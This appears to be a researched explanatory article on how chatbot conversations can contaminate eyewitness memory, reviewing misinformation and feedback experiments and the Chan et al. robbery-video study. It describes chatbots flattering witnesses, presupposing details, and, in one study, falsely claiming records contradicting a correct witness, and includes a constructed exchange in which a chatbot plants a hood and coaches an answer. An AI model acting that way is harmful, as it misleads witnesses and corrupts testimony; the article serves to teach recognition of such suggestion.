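# Chatbot conversations and the contamination of witness memory and testimony

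## How witness memory changes after an event

Contamination is a change in a witness's account caused by outside information, whether or not the witness notices. Chatbots, conversational programs that generate replies with a large language model rather than following a script, have become one source of contamination. Witnesses now use them to go over what they saw, draft statements and practise for cross-examination. A chatbot has no knowledge of the event, but a detail it adds or confirms can enter the witness's account, and the witness may later swear to that detail in good faith.

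Witness memory can change after an event because people reconstruct the event when they recall it, partly from what they took in at the time and partly from general knowledge. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued this in 1932, and *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) extended the idea to information learned after the event. In Loftus's account, a witness takes in only a small part of a scene, and later information about the event is added to what the witness has stored. When someone asks a question, perhaps months later in court, the witness forms a new image from this combined information and answers from it.

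### The classic experiments

Szpitalak and Polczyk (2021), in *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation*, describe the three-stage experiment that most of this research uses. First, participants watch or hear an event, usually in a film, a set of slides or a recording. Later they receive post-event information, which is anything a person learns about an event after it happened, true or false. One group's information includes some false details, either in a written summary or in the wording of questions, while a control group's does not. Finally, everyone answers questions about the original event. The misled group is nearly always less accurate about the details it was misled on, and psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

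In the best-known case, the outside information was a single verb. *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) describes an experiment in which 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents and estimated the cars' speed. Five groups of nine were asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, or the same question with a different verb. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speeds made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a 20 mph collision and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two 40 mph collisions.

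That result might just mean that unsure people lean on the wording when they pick a number. So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, with 150 students and one film. Fifty students got the "smashed" question, fifty got the "hit" question and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all of them were asked whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, and the earlier questions had not mentioned any. In the "smashed" group 16 said yes, against 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the control group. Even among students who had given similar speed estimates, those in the "smashed" group reported glass more often. Loftus and Palmer proposed that the verb had made students remember the accident as more severe, and that broken glass fits a severe accident. Still, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said no.

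Loftus's 1975 experiments used questions that implied a nonexistent object was real. In one, 150 students watched a film of a car accident that had no barn in it. Loftus asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, and asked the other half the same question without the barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

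Students may have reported seeing the barn simply because the word had stuck in their minds. To test this, Loftus compared questions that presupposed an object ("Did you see the children getting on the school bus?") with questions that only asked about it ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"). A week later, averaged over five items that were not in the film, 29.2% of the students who had answered the presupposing questions said they had seen the item, compared with 15.6% after direct questions and 8.4% with no earlier question. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, so the evidence that presupposing an object leads to false reports is much stronger than the evidence that asking about it does.

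True information has the same effect on what people report. In another of these experiments, the film did include a stop sign. Among students who had answered a question mentioning the sign, 53% later said they had seen it, compared with 35% of the others. The extra witnesses were right, but a court that treated their reports as independent confirmation would be relying partly on information from the questioner.

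A suggestion can change what a witness remembers even if the witness doesn't repeat it exactly. In a study by Loftus, students saw eight demonstrators disrupt a class and then answered a question that mentioned either twelve demonstrators or four. A week later, the students whose question mentioned twelve recalled 8.85 demonstrators on average, and those whose question mentioned four recalled 6.40. Only a tenth of each group gave the suggested number itself, and the averages still differed when Loftus excluded those students.

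Half a century of later research has identified conditions that make people more likely to accept misinformation. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) report in *The history of an idea* that people accept it more readily when they encounter it long after the event or repeatedly. Young children and older adults are more susceptible than young adults. People with exceptionally accurate and detailed memories of their own lives accept misinformation as often as anyone else, so a good memory does not guarantee that a witness's account is uncontaminated. A person's score on one kind of suggestibility task also predicts little about their score on another.

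### Altered details and invented events

These experiments all dealt with changed or added details in people's memories of an event they had witnessed. Other studies test whether suggestion can produce a memory of an entire event that never happened. Both kinds of error are false memories, meaning sincere recollections of something that did not happen or happened differently. However, the two kinds of study use very different procedures and find false memories at very different rates.

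The model for the second kind is the "lost in the mall" study, which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. They collected true childhood stories from each participant's relatives and, with the relatives' help, wrote one false story in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age six and an elderly person rescued them. Over several interviews, about a quarter of participants came to remember all or part of the false story.

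Rates in later studies varied widely, partly because researchers disagreed about what to count as a false memory. In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) applied one coding system to 423 reports and classed 30.4% of them as false memories. The rate reached 46.1% when the suggestion included details about the participant's own life and an exercise in imagining the event, with no photograph. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter first reported that 70% of participants in their study had formed a false memory of committing a crime in adolescence, but a re-analysis with stricter criteria put false memories at 26% and classed another 43% as false beliefs, where the person accepts that the event happened without remembering it.

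Critics doubt even the lower figures. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin recoded reports from an Irish repeat of the mall study and concluded that many could be real memories, since plenty of children do get lost. Defenders of the research answer that they would expect memory reconstruction to build false memories from true fragments. That is reasonable as psychology, but it leaves the exact percentage uncertain.

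The 30.4% figure mostly does not apply to a witness who has used a chatbot. It comes from studies in which researchers tried to persuade people, often over several interviews and with a relative's apparent backing, that a whole childhood event had happened. With a chatbot, the concern is that a stray detail from one conversation will end up in a statement about, for example, last week's collision. The experiments on altered details are closer to that case, but their rates depend so heavily on the detail, the delay and the wording that no single figure applies.

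### What changes: the memory, the access or the answer

Psychologists have offered four main explanations of what happens to the original memory when a witness reports a detail that came from an outside source. Each has different consequences for attempts to recover that memory.

One explanation for why witnesses report suggested details is that the new information overwrites the original memory, in which case no interviewer can recover the original. Another is that both memories survive but the newer one makes the older one harder to retrieve, so a better cue might still bring it back. A third is source confusion: the witness remembers a detail but mistakes something they read for something they saw. Questions about where each detail came from might then help to separate them. The last possibility is that the memory has not changed. The witness never noticed the original detail and fills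 the gap with the suggested one, or remembers both and trusts the other source more. A witness who remembers both may only need to be told that they can disagree with that source.

Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recalled that the idea of overwriting went against the textbook view that stored memories are permanent and that forgetting is a failure of retrieval. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza disputed the evidence for overwriting with an argument based on how people guess. Participants in their experiments saw a repairman with a hammer, and some then read that the tool was a screwdriver. In the usual test, participants chose between hammer and screwdriver.

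Suppose that 50 of 100 participants remember the hammer and the other 50 never took it in. Without misinformation, the second 50 guess and half of them are right, so 75 participants answer correctly. With misinformation, perhaps 30 of the second 50 recall reading about a screwdriver and choose it, while the remaining 20 guess and 10 are right. The number of correct answers drops to 60, although nobody has lost a memory of the hammer.

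In McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, people who saw a hammer, some of whom were later told it was a screwdriver, choose between a hammer and a wrench. Because the screwdriver isn't an option, people who never took in the hammer have to guess, whether or not they were misled. Both groups should therefore score the same unless the misinformation damaged real memories. In six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between misled and control items, and concluded that the original memory was intact.

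Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test was not sensitive enough. With only two options, lucky guesses hide small memory losses. When William Benzing, a student of Loftus's, had participants spread points over several options according to how sure they were, he found an effect, though a much smaller one than on the original test. The modified test also offers no answer that matches a blended memory. In an earlier experiment, people saw a green car, read that it was blue, and then chose its colour from a wheel of 30. They tended to pick blue or a bluish green, and the bluish green looks like a compromise between what they had seen and what they had read.

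Later results fall between the two positions. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, pooled 44 results from the modified test. Only 14 were statistically significant on their own, but overall people chose the original item 71.7% of the time when misled and 75.8% when not. On a two-option test, people who have lost a memory still guess correctly about half the time, so the four-point gap implies that about eight people in a hundred lost the use of a memory they would otherwise have had. That estimate could be somewhat high, since researchers may not have published results in the opposite direction.

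Source confusion has firmer support, and Szpitalak and Polczyk call it the most popular explanation today. In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (1994), Belli, Lindsay and colleagues warned participants that the written account contained errors and invited them to put down both versions if they remembered both. In the first experiment, participants still recalled the true detail less often when the account had contradicted it (36.8% of the time) than when it had not (47.2%). Guessing explained part of that gap, but a difference remained on the items where guessing played no role. Some participants also said they had both seen and read a detail that had appeared only in the text.

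Other people know the right answer but give the wrong one. Szpitalak and Polczyk cite research in which experimenters explained the deception afterwards and asked participants again what the film had shown and what the text had said. Many participants who had gone along with the misinformation answered correctly about both.

All of these processes seem to occur, in different people and perhaps in the same person for different details. A meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay, which Loftus and colleagues cite in their 2025 review, found that warning people after they had received misinformation cut its effect by nearly half. Some original memories are therefore not erased and can be recovered. But in some of the studies the warning had no effect, and immediate warnings have failed when people had encountered the false detail more than once.

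Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar conceded that nobody can ever rule out that the original memory is intact but can't be retrieved. It is also hard in practice to confirm that a witness has recovered the original memory. When a witness replaces a suggested detail with another, the new answer doesn't show whether the witness remembered it or guessed.

### How a chatbot produces a detail

A large language model is a statistical model of text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents by having it predict the next word or part of a word and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies. When a user sends a message, the program calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the conversation so far. It picks one, adds it and repeats the process until the reply is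 complete, and no step requires it to check the reply against what actually happened.

Suppose a witness tells a chatbot that a man ran out of a jeweller's and drove off, and asks for help turning this into a clear statement. The draft may say the man was carrying a bag, which the witness did not mention, because bags are common in stories like this. Later replies can then build on that detail. The chatbot might ask which hand the man held the bag in, which presupposes the bag just as Loftus's question presupposed the barn.

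Some chatbots can also search the web or read a photograph that the user uploads, so their replies may contain true information about the event. For the witness, this is still post-event information, just as a newspaper report would be.

Such details are hard to catch because they are plausible. People resist misinformation when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember, but a plausible detail that fills a gap in memory leaves no conflict to notice. An experiment by Chan and colleagues, which the 2025 review describes, found more false memories after interviews by a chatbot than after a more conventional method.

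### Contamination, lying, coaching and familiarisation

In honest contamination the witness believes the detail and reports it as a memory. Cross-examination that looks for dishonesty will find none.

A lying witness gives evidence that they do not believe. They may still remember the event accurately and could report that memory if they chose to.

Coaching, which means training witnesses on the content of their evidence, is forbidden in English proceedings. A coached witness may sincerely believe their account by the time of the trial, because rehearsal also supplies post-event information that can change what they remember.

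Familiarisation, which is permitted in England, means explaining court procedure and how to give evidence, without discussing the content of that evidence. A witness can ask a chatbot what happens in cross-examination within those limits, but using it to practise answers about the collision goes beyond familiarisation.

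## Recognising suggestion in a chatbot conversation

When two witnesses discuss what they saw, usually nobody can work out afterwards who mentioned what first. With a saved chatbot conversation, a reader can do this by listing every factual claim in the last version of the account and searching backwards for the message where each one first appears. A claim that first appears in one of the chatbot's replies is post-event information, while one that the witness typed first, in reply to an open question, did not come from the chatbot.

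This search will find an added detail such as a knife or van, but it will miss a "maybe" that disappears from one message to the next, or a compliment that makes the witness more confident. The reader therefore also has to go through the messages in order. Six features are worth marking, and one reply can contain several. A mark means that the witness met a suggestion, but it does not prove that their memory changed, since most of the students Loftus and Palmer asked the "smashed" question did not later report seeing broken glass.

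### Questions that presuppose a detail

A suggestive question presupposes a detail or signals which answer is wanted. A simple way to find a presupposition is to answer "no" and see what is still assumed. Answering "no" to "Did he drop the knife?" still implies that there was a man with a knife, while answering "no" to "Did you see a knife?" does not. Loftus asked her students how fast a car was going when it passed a barn, so any speed they gave would have left the barn unchallenged.

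Signs that can help identify suggestion include "the" before an object nobody has mentioned, the words "which", "how many", "still" and "again", and clauses that begin with "when" or "after". For example, "What did he do after he got out of the van?" implies that there was a van and that he had been in it. The question only repeats the witness's own account if they had already described a man getting out of a van, but it adds both details if they had written that he was standing next to a vehicle.

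Witnesses can introduce a suggestion themselves. Someone who asks "Why would the driver have been looking at his phone?" may only be speculating, but a reply that lists reasons why drivers look at their phones treats the phone use as fact. The reader should mark that reply and note that the witness mentioned the phone first.

Questions that only ask whether something was there deserve less weight, because the evidence that they lead to false reports is much weaker.

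### Confirming feedback

Confirming feedback is a reply telling a witness that an answer was right or helpful. It changes the witness's memory of how sure they were, without adding any detail to the account. This matters in court because jurors rely heavily on a witness's confidence when they judge accuracy.

Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield demonstrated the effect in 1998. Their participants watched security-camera footage and then picked someone from a lineup that did not include the culprit, so every choice was wrong. Some of them then heard "Good, you identified the suspect." Compared with participants who heard nothing, they remembered being more certain when they chose, and reported a better view of the culprit and an easier decision. *A New Method of Studying Confidence Malleability* (Greenspan, 2018) gives the difference in remembered certainty as 1.56 standard deviations, which is very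 large for a psychology experiment.

Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, ran a similar experiment with 253 students and a one-minute video of a man dropping a bomb down an air shaft. Again, every identification was wrong. Students who were told they had picked the suspect later recalled being 64% to 76% certain on average, depending on when the feedback and the questions came. Without feedback, the averages were 37% and 44%. Students given confirming feedback were also roughly twice as willing to testify. Waiting 48 hours before giving the feedback, or before asking the questions, made no significant difference.

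Witnesses are poor judges of whether confirming feedback has influenced them. Of the students who got such feedback, 65% denied that it had affected how certain they said they were. Yet Wells and colleagues found a similar gap in confidence between students whose answers were confirmed and those whose answers were contradicted, whether or not the students admitted any influence. A witness's assurance that a chatbot's compliments made no difference is therefore weak evidence that they didn't.

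The effect is well established. Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), in *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later*, pooled experiments with 7,000 participants and found that confirming feedback reliably inflated witnesses' reports of their certainty and viewing conditions. Kenchel, Greenspan and colleagues, in *In your own words, how certain are you?*, found the effect when people stated their confidence in words. Wright and Skagerberg (2007), in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, observed it among 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom.

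All of this research concerns faces in lineups, where the person giving the feedback could plausibly know the right answer, but a chatbot doesn't have that information. Greenspan describes an experiment in which the effect disappeared once witnesses had reason to distrust the person giving feedback, so a witness who remembers this limitation may be less affected. But a witness who has just had several accurate answers about court procedure from the same chatbot may also trust its feedback about what they saw.

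Chatbots are prone to giving this kind of feedback because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is training on people's ratings, since people may rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them. In a transcript, the pattern of praise matters more than the amount. A "thank you" after every message gives the witness no clue about which answers were right. But if "That's a really clear detail" follows each definite answer and another question follows each hedged one, the witness can easily conclude that they ought to sound certain.

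The feedback experiments can't show how often chatbots give such feedback, because in those studies it came from people or fixed scripts. Studies of sycophancy or leading questions in chatbots that answer trivia, give advice or run surveys would also be a weak guide to witness interviews, because their users are not describing an event from memory. The transcript of a particular witness's conversation is better evidence of suggestion in that case than an average rate.

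### Summaries that fill gaps or drop "I think"

When a witness asks a chatbot to "write this up properly", it can add details that make the story run smoothly and remove words that showed doubt. The witness then reads the result as a version of their own account.

People are often wrong about which parts of a shared text came from them. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people for ideas on eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants worked alone on half the problems and with a chatbot on the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later they reread the sentences and said whether each idea, and each sentence, was their own work or made with AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

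| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot supplied an idea and participants put it into words, they usually mistakenly claimed the idea as their own. They were about as confident when they were wrong about whose idea it was as when they were right.

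Zindulka and colleagues tested ideas and wording rather than witnessed events. A witness can check a detail against what they saw and heard, but someone solving a problem about plastic waste has nothing similar to check against, so the study's percentages should not be applied to witnesses. The result is still a reason for concern when a witness reads a detail in a chatbot's draft and later describes it to the police in their own words.

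Greenspan's own experiments tested something close to the lost "I think". In the first, participants watched a theft, picked the thief from a set of photographs and rated their certainty out of 100. A week later, Greenspan gave most of them a false reminder of their rating, usually off by 20 points, and asked them to explain it. Only 7 of the 412 people who got a false reminder objected while explaining it.

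The evidence is more mixed on whether the altered reminders changed how confident people remembered being. Greenspan's main analysis covered people who had picked someone from the first lineup and received the full alteration. Those given an inflated reminder had rated their confidence at 44.2 on average and later remembered it as 53.9, while those given a lowered reminder went from 55.7 to 42.4. People given no reminder moved only from 53.4 to 56.4. But when Greenspan included nearly everyone, the people with no reminder had also become more confident, and the inflated reminder no longer produced a significantly larger rise than theirs. The published version, *Eyewitness Confidence Malleability* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2020), covers two studies and 907 people. It reports that inflated reminders did lead people to remember greater confidence, and that confidence also grew without any feedback.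 There is therefore strong evidence that witnesses overlook a change to their stated confidence, but weaker evidence that an overstatement makes them surer than time alone would.

A reader can check a summary by comparing each sentence with the witness's earlier messages. The reader should mark any "about", "maybe" or "sort of" that the summary has dropped, and any "then" or "because" that it has added. Added words like these can give the account a new order of events or a motive, even if no new objects appear in it.

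### Suggested answers

A chatbot can suggest an answer to the witness without presupposing anything. It may offer a choice ("Was he in his twenties or his thirties?"), give an example ("For instance, was he limping?") or write a model answer. A choice between two options also leaves out "neither" and "I don't know".

Discussion between witnesses is a useful comparison. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with some items missing from the other. Some pairs discussed the crime before each person took a memory test alone, while others had no discussion. Of the people who had talked, 71% reported items they had picked up in the discussion. The participants aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than those aged 18 to 30, although older adults are generally more susceptible in misinformation research.

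Someone may repeat a partner's detail to avoid disagreeing, because they assume the partner had a better view, or because they have come to remember it. The 71% figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons. People probably feel less need to avoid disagreeing with a chatbot than with another person.

Trusting another witness can also be reasonable, because that person was there. A chatbot was not, so its suggestion is usually no evidence about the event. Whether the witness treats it as evidence depends on how they see the source. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) reviews experiments in which misinformation had more effect when it came from someone who seemed unbiased or knowledgeable. In one, a memory psychologist misled people more than a four-year-old boy did. A chatbot that writes fluently and has no stake in the case could seem both knowledgeable and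 unbiased.

A chatbot that says "Just give me your best guess" is also using suggestion, even though it has supplied no answer. Maria Zaragoza and colleagues pressed participants to make up details of an event they had witnessed. The participants knew at the time that they were inventing the details, but later misremembered where they had come from.

### The witness's own guess returned as fact

A guess becomes more dangerous when the chatbot repeats it as something the witness reported, as in "As you said, the car was red." The guess then appears to come from the witness's own memory, which few people think to question.

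The closest experiments use choice blindness, the failure to notice that a choice presented as your own is not the one you made. In the original version, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researcher secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

Stille and colleagues applied this to witness memory. They showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked them to mark on a line how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as that the older man wore glasses. Using stickers hidden in the questionnaire, the experimenters changed three of each person's answers and then asked the participants to explain what they had seen. Participants accepted 39% of the altered answers, and 72% of them accepted at least one. On a final questionnaire soon afterwards, 68% of the accepted answers had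 shifted in the direction of the alteration. By comparison, participants changed 19% of the answers that nobody had altered.

People caught large changes more often than small ones, which suggests a witness will be more likely to miss a change from "maybe" to "yes" than one from "no" to "yes". Many participants who corrected an altered answer assumed they had made a careless mark, and 64% of the corrected marks ended up slightly to the altered side of the original.

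These figures warrant caution. Participants completed the final questionnaire only minutes after defending the altered answers, so some may have wanted to be consistent, and nobody tested whether the change lasted. Acceptance rates also vary widely. Stille and colleagues cite a field study in which people accepted 41% of swapped face identifications, and later laboratory experiments by the same researchers in which the rate was between zero and 6%. Unlike Stille's participants, a chatbot user can also scroll up to see what they wrote.

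When a chatbot uses phrases such as "as you said", "you mentioned" or "based on your description", the reader of the transcript should check the witness's earlier message for both what they described and how sure they were. If the witness wrote "red, but I'm guessing", then "you said it was red" alters their account by leaving out the doubt.

### Repeated rehearsal

A witness who recalls an event will usually remember it better later. Some of the experiments that Stille and colleagues review also found that people who recalled an event early were less affected by later misinformation. Other experiments found that early recall made people more susceptible to it, an effect psychologists call retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

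Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025), in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, showed participants a 22-minute film clip of a jewellery-shop burglary. The next day, half of them answered 24 questions about it while the rest played a computer game. Everyone then listened to a recorded description of the burglary that was right about some details, wrong about others and vague about the rest, and answered the 24 questions. Where the recording had been wrong, participants who had taken the earlier test gave the false detail 48% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not.

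The early test did not damage memory by itself. The two groups were equally accurate on details the recording had left vague, and the people who took the earlier test did better on details it had described correctly, at 73% correct against 53%. They had apparently learned more from the recording, whether it was true or false. Being asked about a detail may make people pay more attention when it comes up again. In earlier research, people who had taken a test spent longer reading about the details it covered. Alternatively, retrieving a memory may make it temporarily easier to change. Wulff and colleagues could not rule out either explanation, although warning people promptly about the recording did help them report more of the original details.

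The kind of recall also seems to matter. According to research that Stille and colleagues cite, early recall raised suggestibility only when it involved specific questions that came up again in the final test. Rehearsal with a chatbot can easily follow that pattern, as when a witness answers a question about the jacket, reads an improved version of the answer, and then answers the same question again. It therefore matters what came between attempts. Two attempts separated by a draft containing a false detail are more worrying than three with nothing in between.

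Even neutral practice can affect confidence. Greenspan describes a 1981 experiment in which witnesses received a short briefing before cross-examination. The briefing warned them that the lawyer would try to discredit them and would probably ask about details, but it contained no leading information. The witnesses became more confident, and most of the increase came from witnesses who were wrong.

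### A constructed exchange with suggestion

The following exchange is constructed, and no real witness wrote it. It has eight messages, starting with the witness and alternating from there.

A witness asks a chatbot for help with a statement. They write that a man shoved a woman outside a station and ran off, and that he wore "a dark jacket, I think". The chatbot replies, "Of course. Was the jacket black or navy, and did he have the hood up?" The witness answers, "Black, maybe? I'm guessing. I didn't notice a hood."

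The chatbot next replies, "Black is a really helpful detail, well done. Hoods are easy to miss when someone is running. Could it have been down?" The witness writes that they suppose it could have been. The chatbot then offers a draft that reads, "As you described, the man was wearing a black jacket with the hood down."

The witness accepts the draft and asks to practise for cross-examination. In the eighth message the chatbot writes: "The barrister may ask what he was wearing. A strong answer would be: 'He was wearing a black hooded jacket.' Let's repeat it until it feels natural."

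The witness never reported seeing a hood and only guessed that the colour was black. All four chatbot replies are harmful. Each alternative reply below is written for the conversation as it stood at that point.

| Harmful message | What to mark | Neutral alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Second: black or navy, hood up? | Presupposes a hood, offers two colours and drops "I think" | "Please describe what you remember of him in your own words, including anything you're unsure of." |
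| Fourth: praise for "black", hood down? | Confirms a guess and explains away the witness's answer about the hood | "Thank you. It's fine to leave out anything you don't remember." |
| Sixth: the draft | Returns the guess as fact, adds the hood and removes every sign of doubt | "Your first message said 'a dark jacket, I think'. I suggested black and a hood, so I've left both out." |
| Eighth: the practice answer | Supplies the answer and invites the witness to rehearse it | "I can explain how cross-examination works, but I shouldn't help you practise answers about what you saw." |

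The witness first answered clearly, "I didn't notice a hood," and the hood entered the account only because the chatbot asked again. A reader who saw only the final draft could not know this. The neutral sixth message helps but does not undo the suggestion, since the witness has already read about a hood twice by then.

### A constructed exchange without suggestion

In another constructed exchange, the same witness asks who will question them in court and what to do if they can't remember something. The chatbot replies: "The side that called you asks questions first, and then the other side can cross-examine you. If you don't remember, say so. You don't need to tell me what you saw." The witness then asks what to do about a confusing question, and the chatbot says they can ask the lawyer to repeat or rephrase it.

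None of the six features appears here. The witness has learned about procedure, which is familiarisation, and neither of them has mentioned the jacket.

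## What experiments with chatbots have found

Psychologists have run only a few experiments on chatbots and witness memory. Two found clear increases in false memories, but the researchers had set up both chatbots to mislead people. In a third, every participant wrote a witness statement with an ordinary chatbot, so there was no comparison group. These studies are good evidence that a chatbot can contaminate an account, but a court can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

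### A robbery video and a misleading interviewer

For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. The participants could not pause the video. After they played a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

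The control group answered no questions at this stage. A second group filled in an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions. A third got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which asked each one, waited for an answer and moved on. The fourth got them from a generative chatbot, which used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to comment on people's answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

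Five of the 25 questions were misleading, in the same way as Loftus's question about the barn. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The others introduced false details: a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

After another short break, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". For questions about the five false details, the researchers counted any answer above the midpoint as a false memory. A week later, 194 participants answered the same questions again. The table shows the average percentage of the five false details that people reported.

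| Group | Immediately | Ratio to control | After a week | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 1.0 | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 2.0 | 29.2% | 1.4 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 2.5 | 28.4% | 1.4 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 3.4 | 36.8% | 1.8 |

In the first test, the group using the generative chatbot reported significantly more false details than any other group. The scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ significantly, so there is no clear evidence that asking the questions in a chat window made them more misleading.

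The percentages are shares of details, not of people, although Chan and colleagues write at one point that 36.4% of users were misled. In the Bloomberg column *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, Flam writes that about a third of the people who got misleading questions later recalled the robbers arriving by car. Chan and colleagues give no separate figure for the car, so Flam may have mistaken the overall rate for a share of people.

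More than 36.4% of the generative chatbot's group must have had at least one false memory. The group reported an average of 1.82 false details, with a standard deviation of 1.24, which is only possible if at least two-thirds of the group reported one or more. By the same calculation, at least a quarter of the control group, which nobody had misled, also reported at least one.

### The difference after a week

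The MIT Media Lab, where most of the team worked, reports in its summary of the research that generative chatbots produced over three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition. A week later the ratio was 1.8, because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled while the generative chatbot group's had hardly changed. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, or from 1.3 details per person to 0.8.

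Forgetting probably explains part of the rise in the control group, since people who no longer remember a robber's clothes have to guess. The first test may also have contributed, because it asked everyone whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. A week later, some people may have remembered a tattoo but not that it came from a question. Chan and colleagues suggest this kind of source confusion as a possible cause.

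After a week, people who had talked to the generative chatbot still reported significantly more false details than the control group, but they no longer differed significantly from the survey group or the scripted chatbot's group. Trials usually take place months after the event, so these later figures are a better guide for a court than the earlier ones, though they cover only one week.

Chan and colleagues take the steady rate as a sign that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than other false memories. The averages can't establish that, because some people may have lost a false detail during the week while others gained one.

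The results on confidence are also less clear than they first appear. The researchers scored each false memory from 1 to 3 by how far the answer was above the midpoint. In the first test, the average was 1.02 for the generative chatbot group, 0.84 for the survey group, 0.81 for the scripted chatbot group and 0.48 for the control group. All three misled groups scored significantly higher than the control group but did not differ significantly from each other. A week later, the generative chatbot group averaged 1.12, significantly higher than the control group's 0.68 and the scripted chatbot group's 0.79. The difference from the survey group's 0.78 was not quite significant.

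However, a false memory always scores at least 1, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros, presumably from people who had no false memories. A group with more false memories would then get a higher average even if its members were no more confident in each one. The lineup experiments on confirming feedback are much stronger evidence that a reply can inflate a witness's confidence.

Chan and colleagues also tested what made people more susceptible. They had predicted that age, gender and education would matter, but none had a significant effect, nor did how trustworthy people found the AI. People with less experience of chatbots reported more false details, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. These two results are hard to reconcile, and measures that overlap this much can show opposite effects in a statistical model for technical reasons. The results are therefore a poor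 basis for judging whether a particular witness was more or less at risk.

### What the generative chatbot added

The researchers wrote all 25 questions in advance, including the false details, and everyone was asked the same ones. The language model only wrote the comments that followed each answer. MIT News quotes a Fortune article that mistakenly credits the result to the chatbot's ability to shape each question around earlier answers.

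The researchers also told the model to call an answer "in line with the evidence", or something similar, when someone accepted a false detail, and usually to add details of its own. When someone disagreed, the model was told to reply that the answer did not fit the evidence or what most people had said.

One participant agreed there had been a camera where the robbers dropped off the car. The chatbot told them they were correct, mentioned the car twice more and added that the camera had probably filmed it. Another participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have" and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. That participant reported seeing a tattoo in the test.

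Chan and colleagues name sycophancy as a critical factor in people's confidence in their false memories. That fits the exchange about the camera, but in the exchange about the tattoo the chatbot did something closer to the opposite. Instead of going along with the participant's doubt, as a sycophantic chatbot would have, it argued with a witness who was right and claimed to have records that proved the witness wrong.

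Comparing the two chatbots can't separate the effect of the language model from the effect of feedback, because the scripted chatbot gave no feedback. A script that answered every "yes" with "That is in line with the evidence" might have misled people just as often. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Maria Zaragoza and colleagues in which confirming feedback increased false memories in witness interviews. The generative chatbot also repeated the false details in new words, and repetition tends to strengthen misinformation.

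The experiment had no human interviewer. A police officer who asked the same questions and gave the same assurances might have misled people as much as the chatbot did or more. The nearest comparison that Chan and colleagues mention is a study in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test and influenced them about as much as humans did. However, that study tested memory for words rather than for a crime.

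Some participants may also have changed their answers but not their memories, because they thought a police system was telling them what the evidence showed. In the final test, participants had to say what they had seen, but not where they had learned each detail.

A lawyer could therefore cite this experiment as evidence that questions with false premises, followed by false assurances, lead more people to report things that did not happen. The lawyer would be wrong to tell a jury that a witness who has used a chatbot has a 36% chance of having a false memory.

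### False details about an article

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), another experiment by members of the same team, compared chatbot conversations with written summaries. In it, 180 people each read an article and were then divided into five groups. One group did nothing more. Two groups read an AI-generated summary, which was accurate for one group and contained false points for the other. The last two groups discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other.

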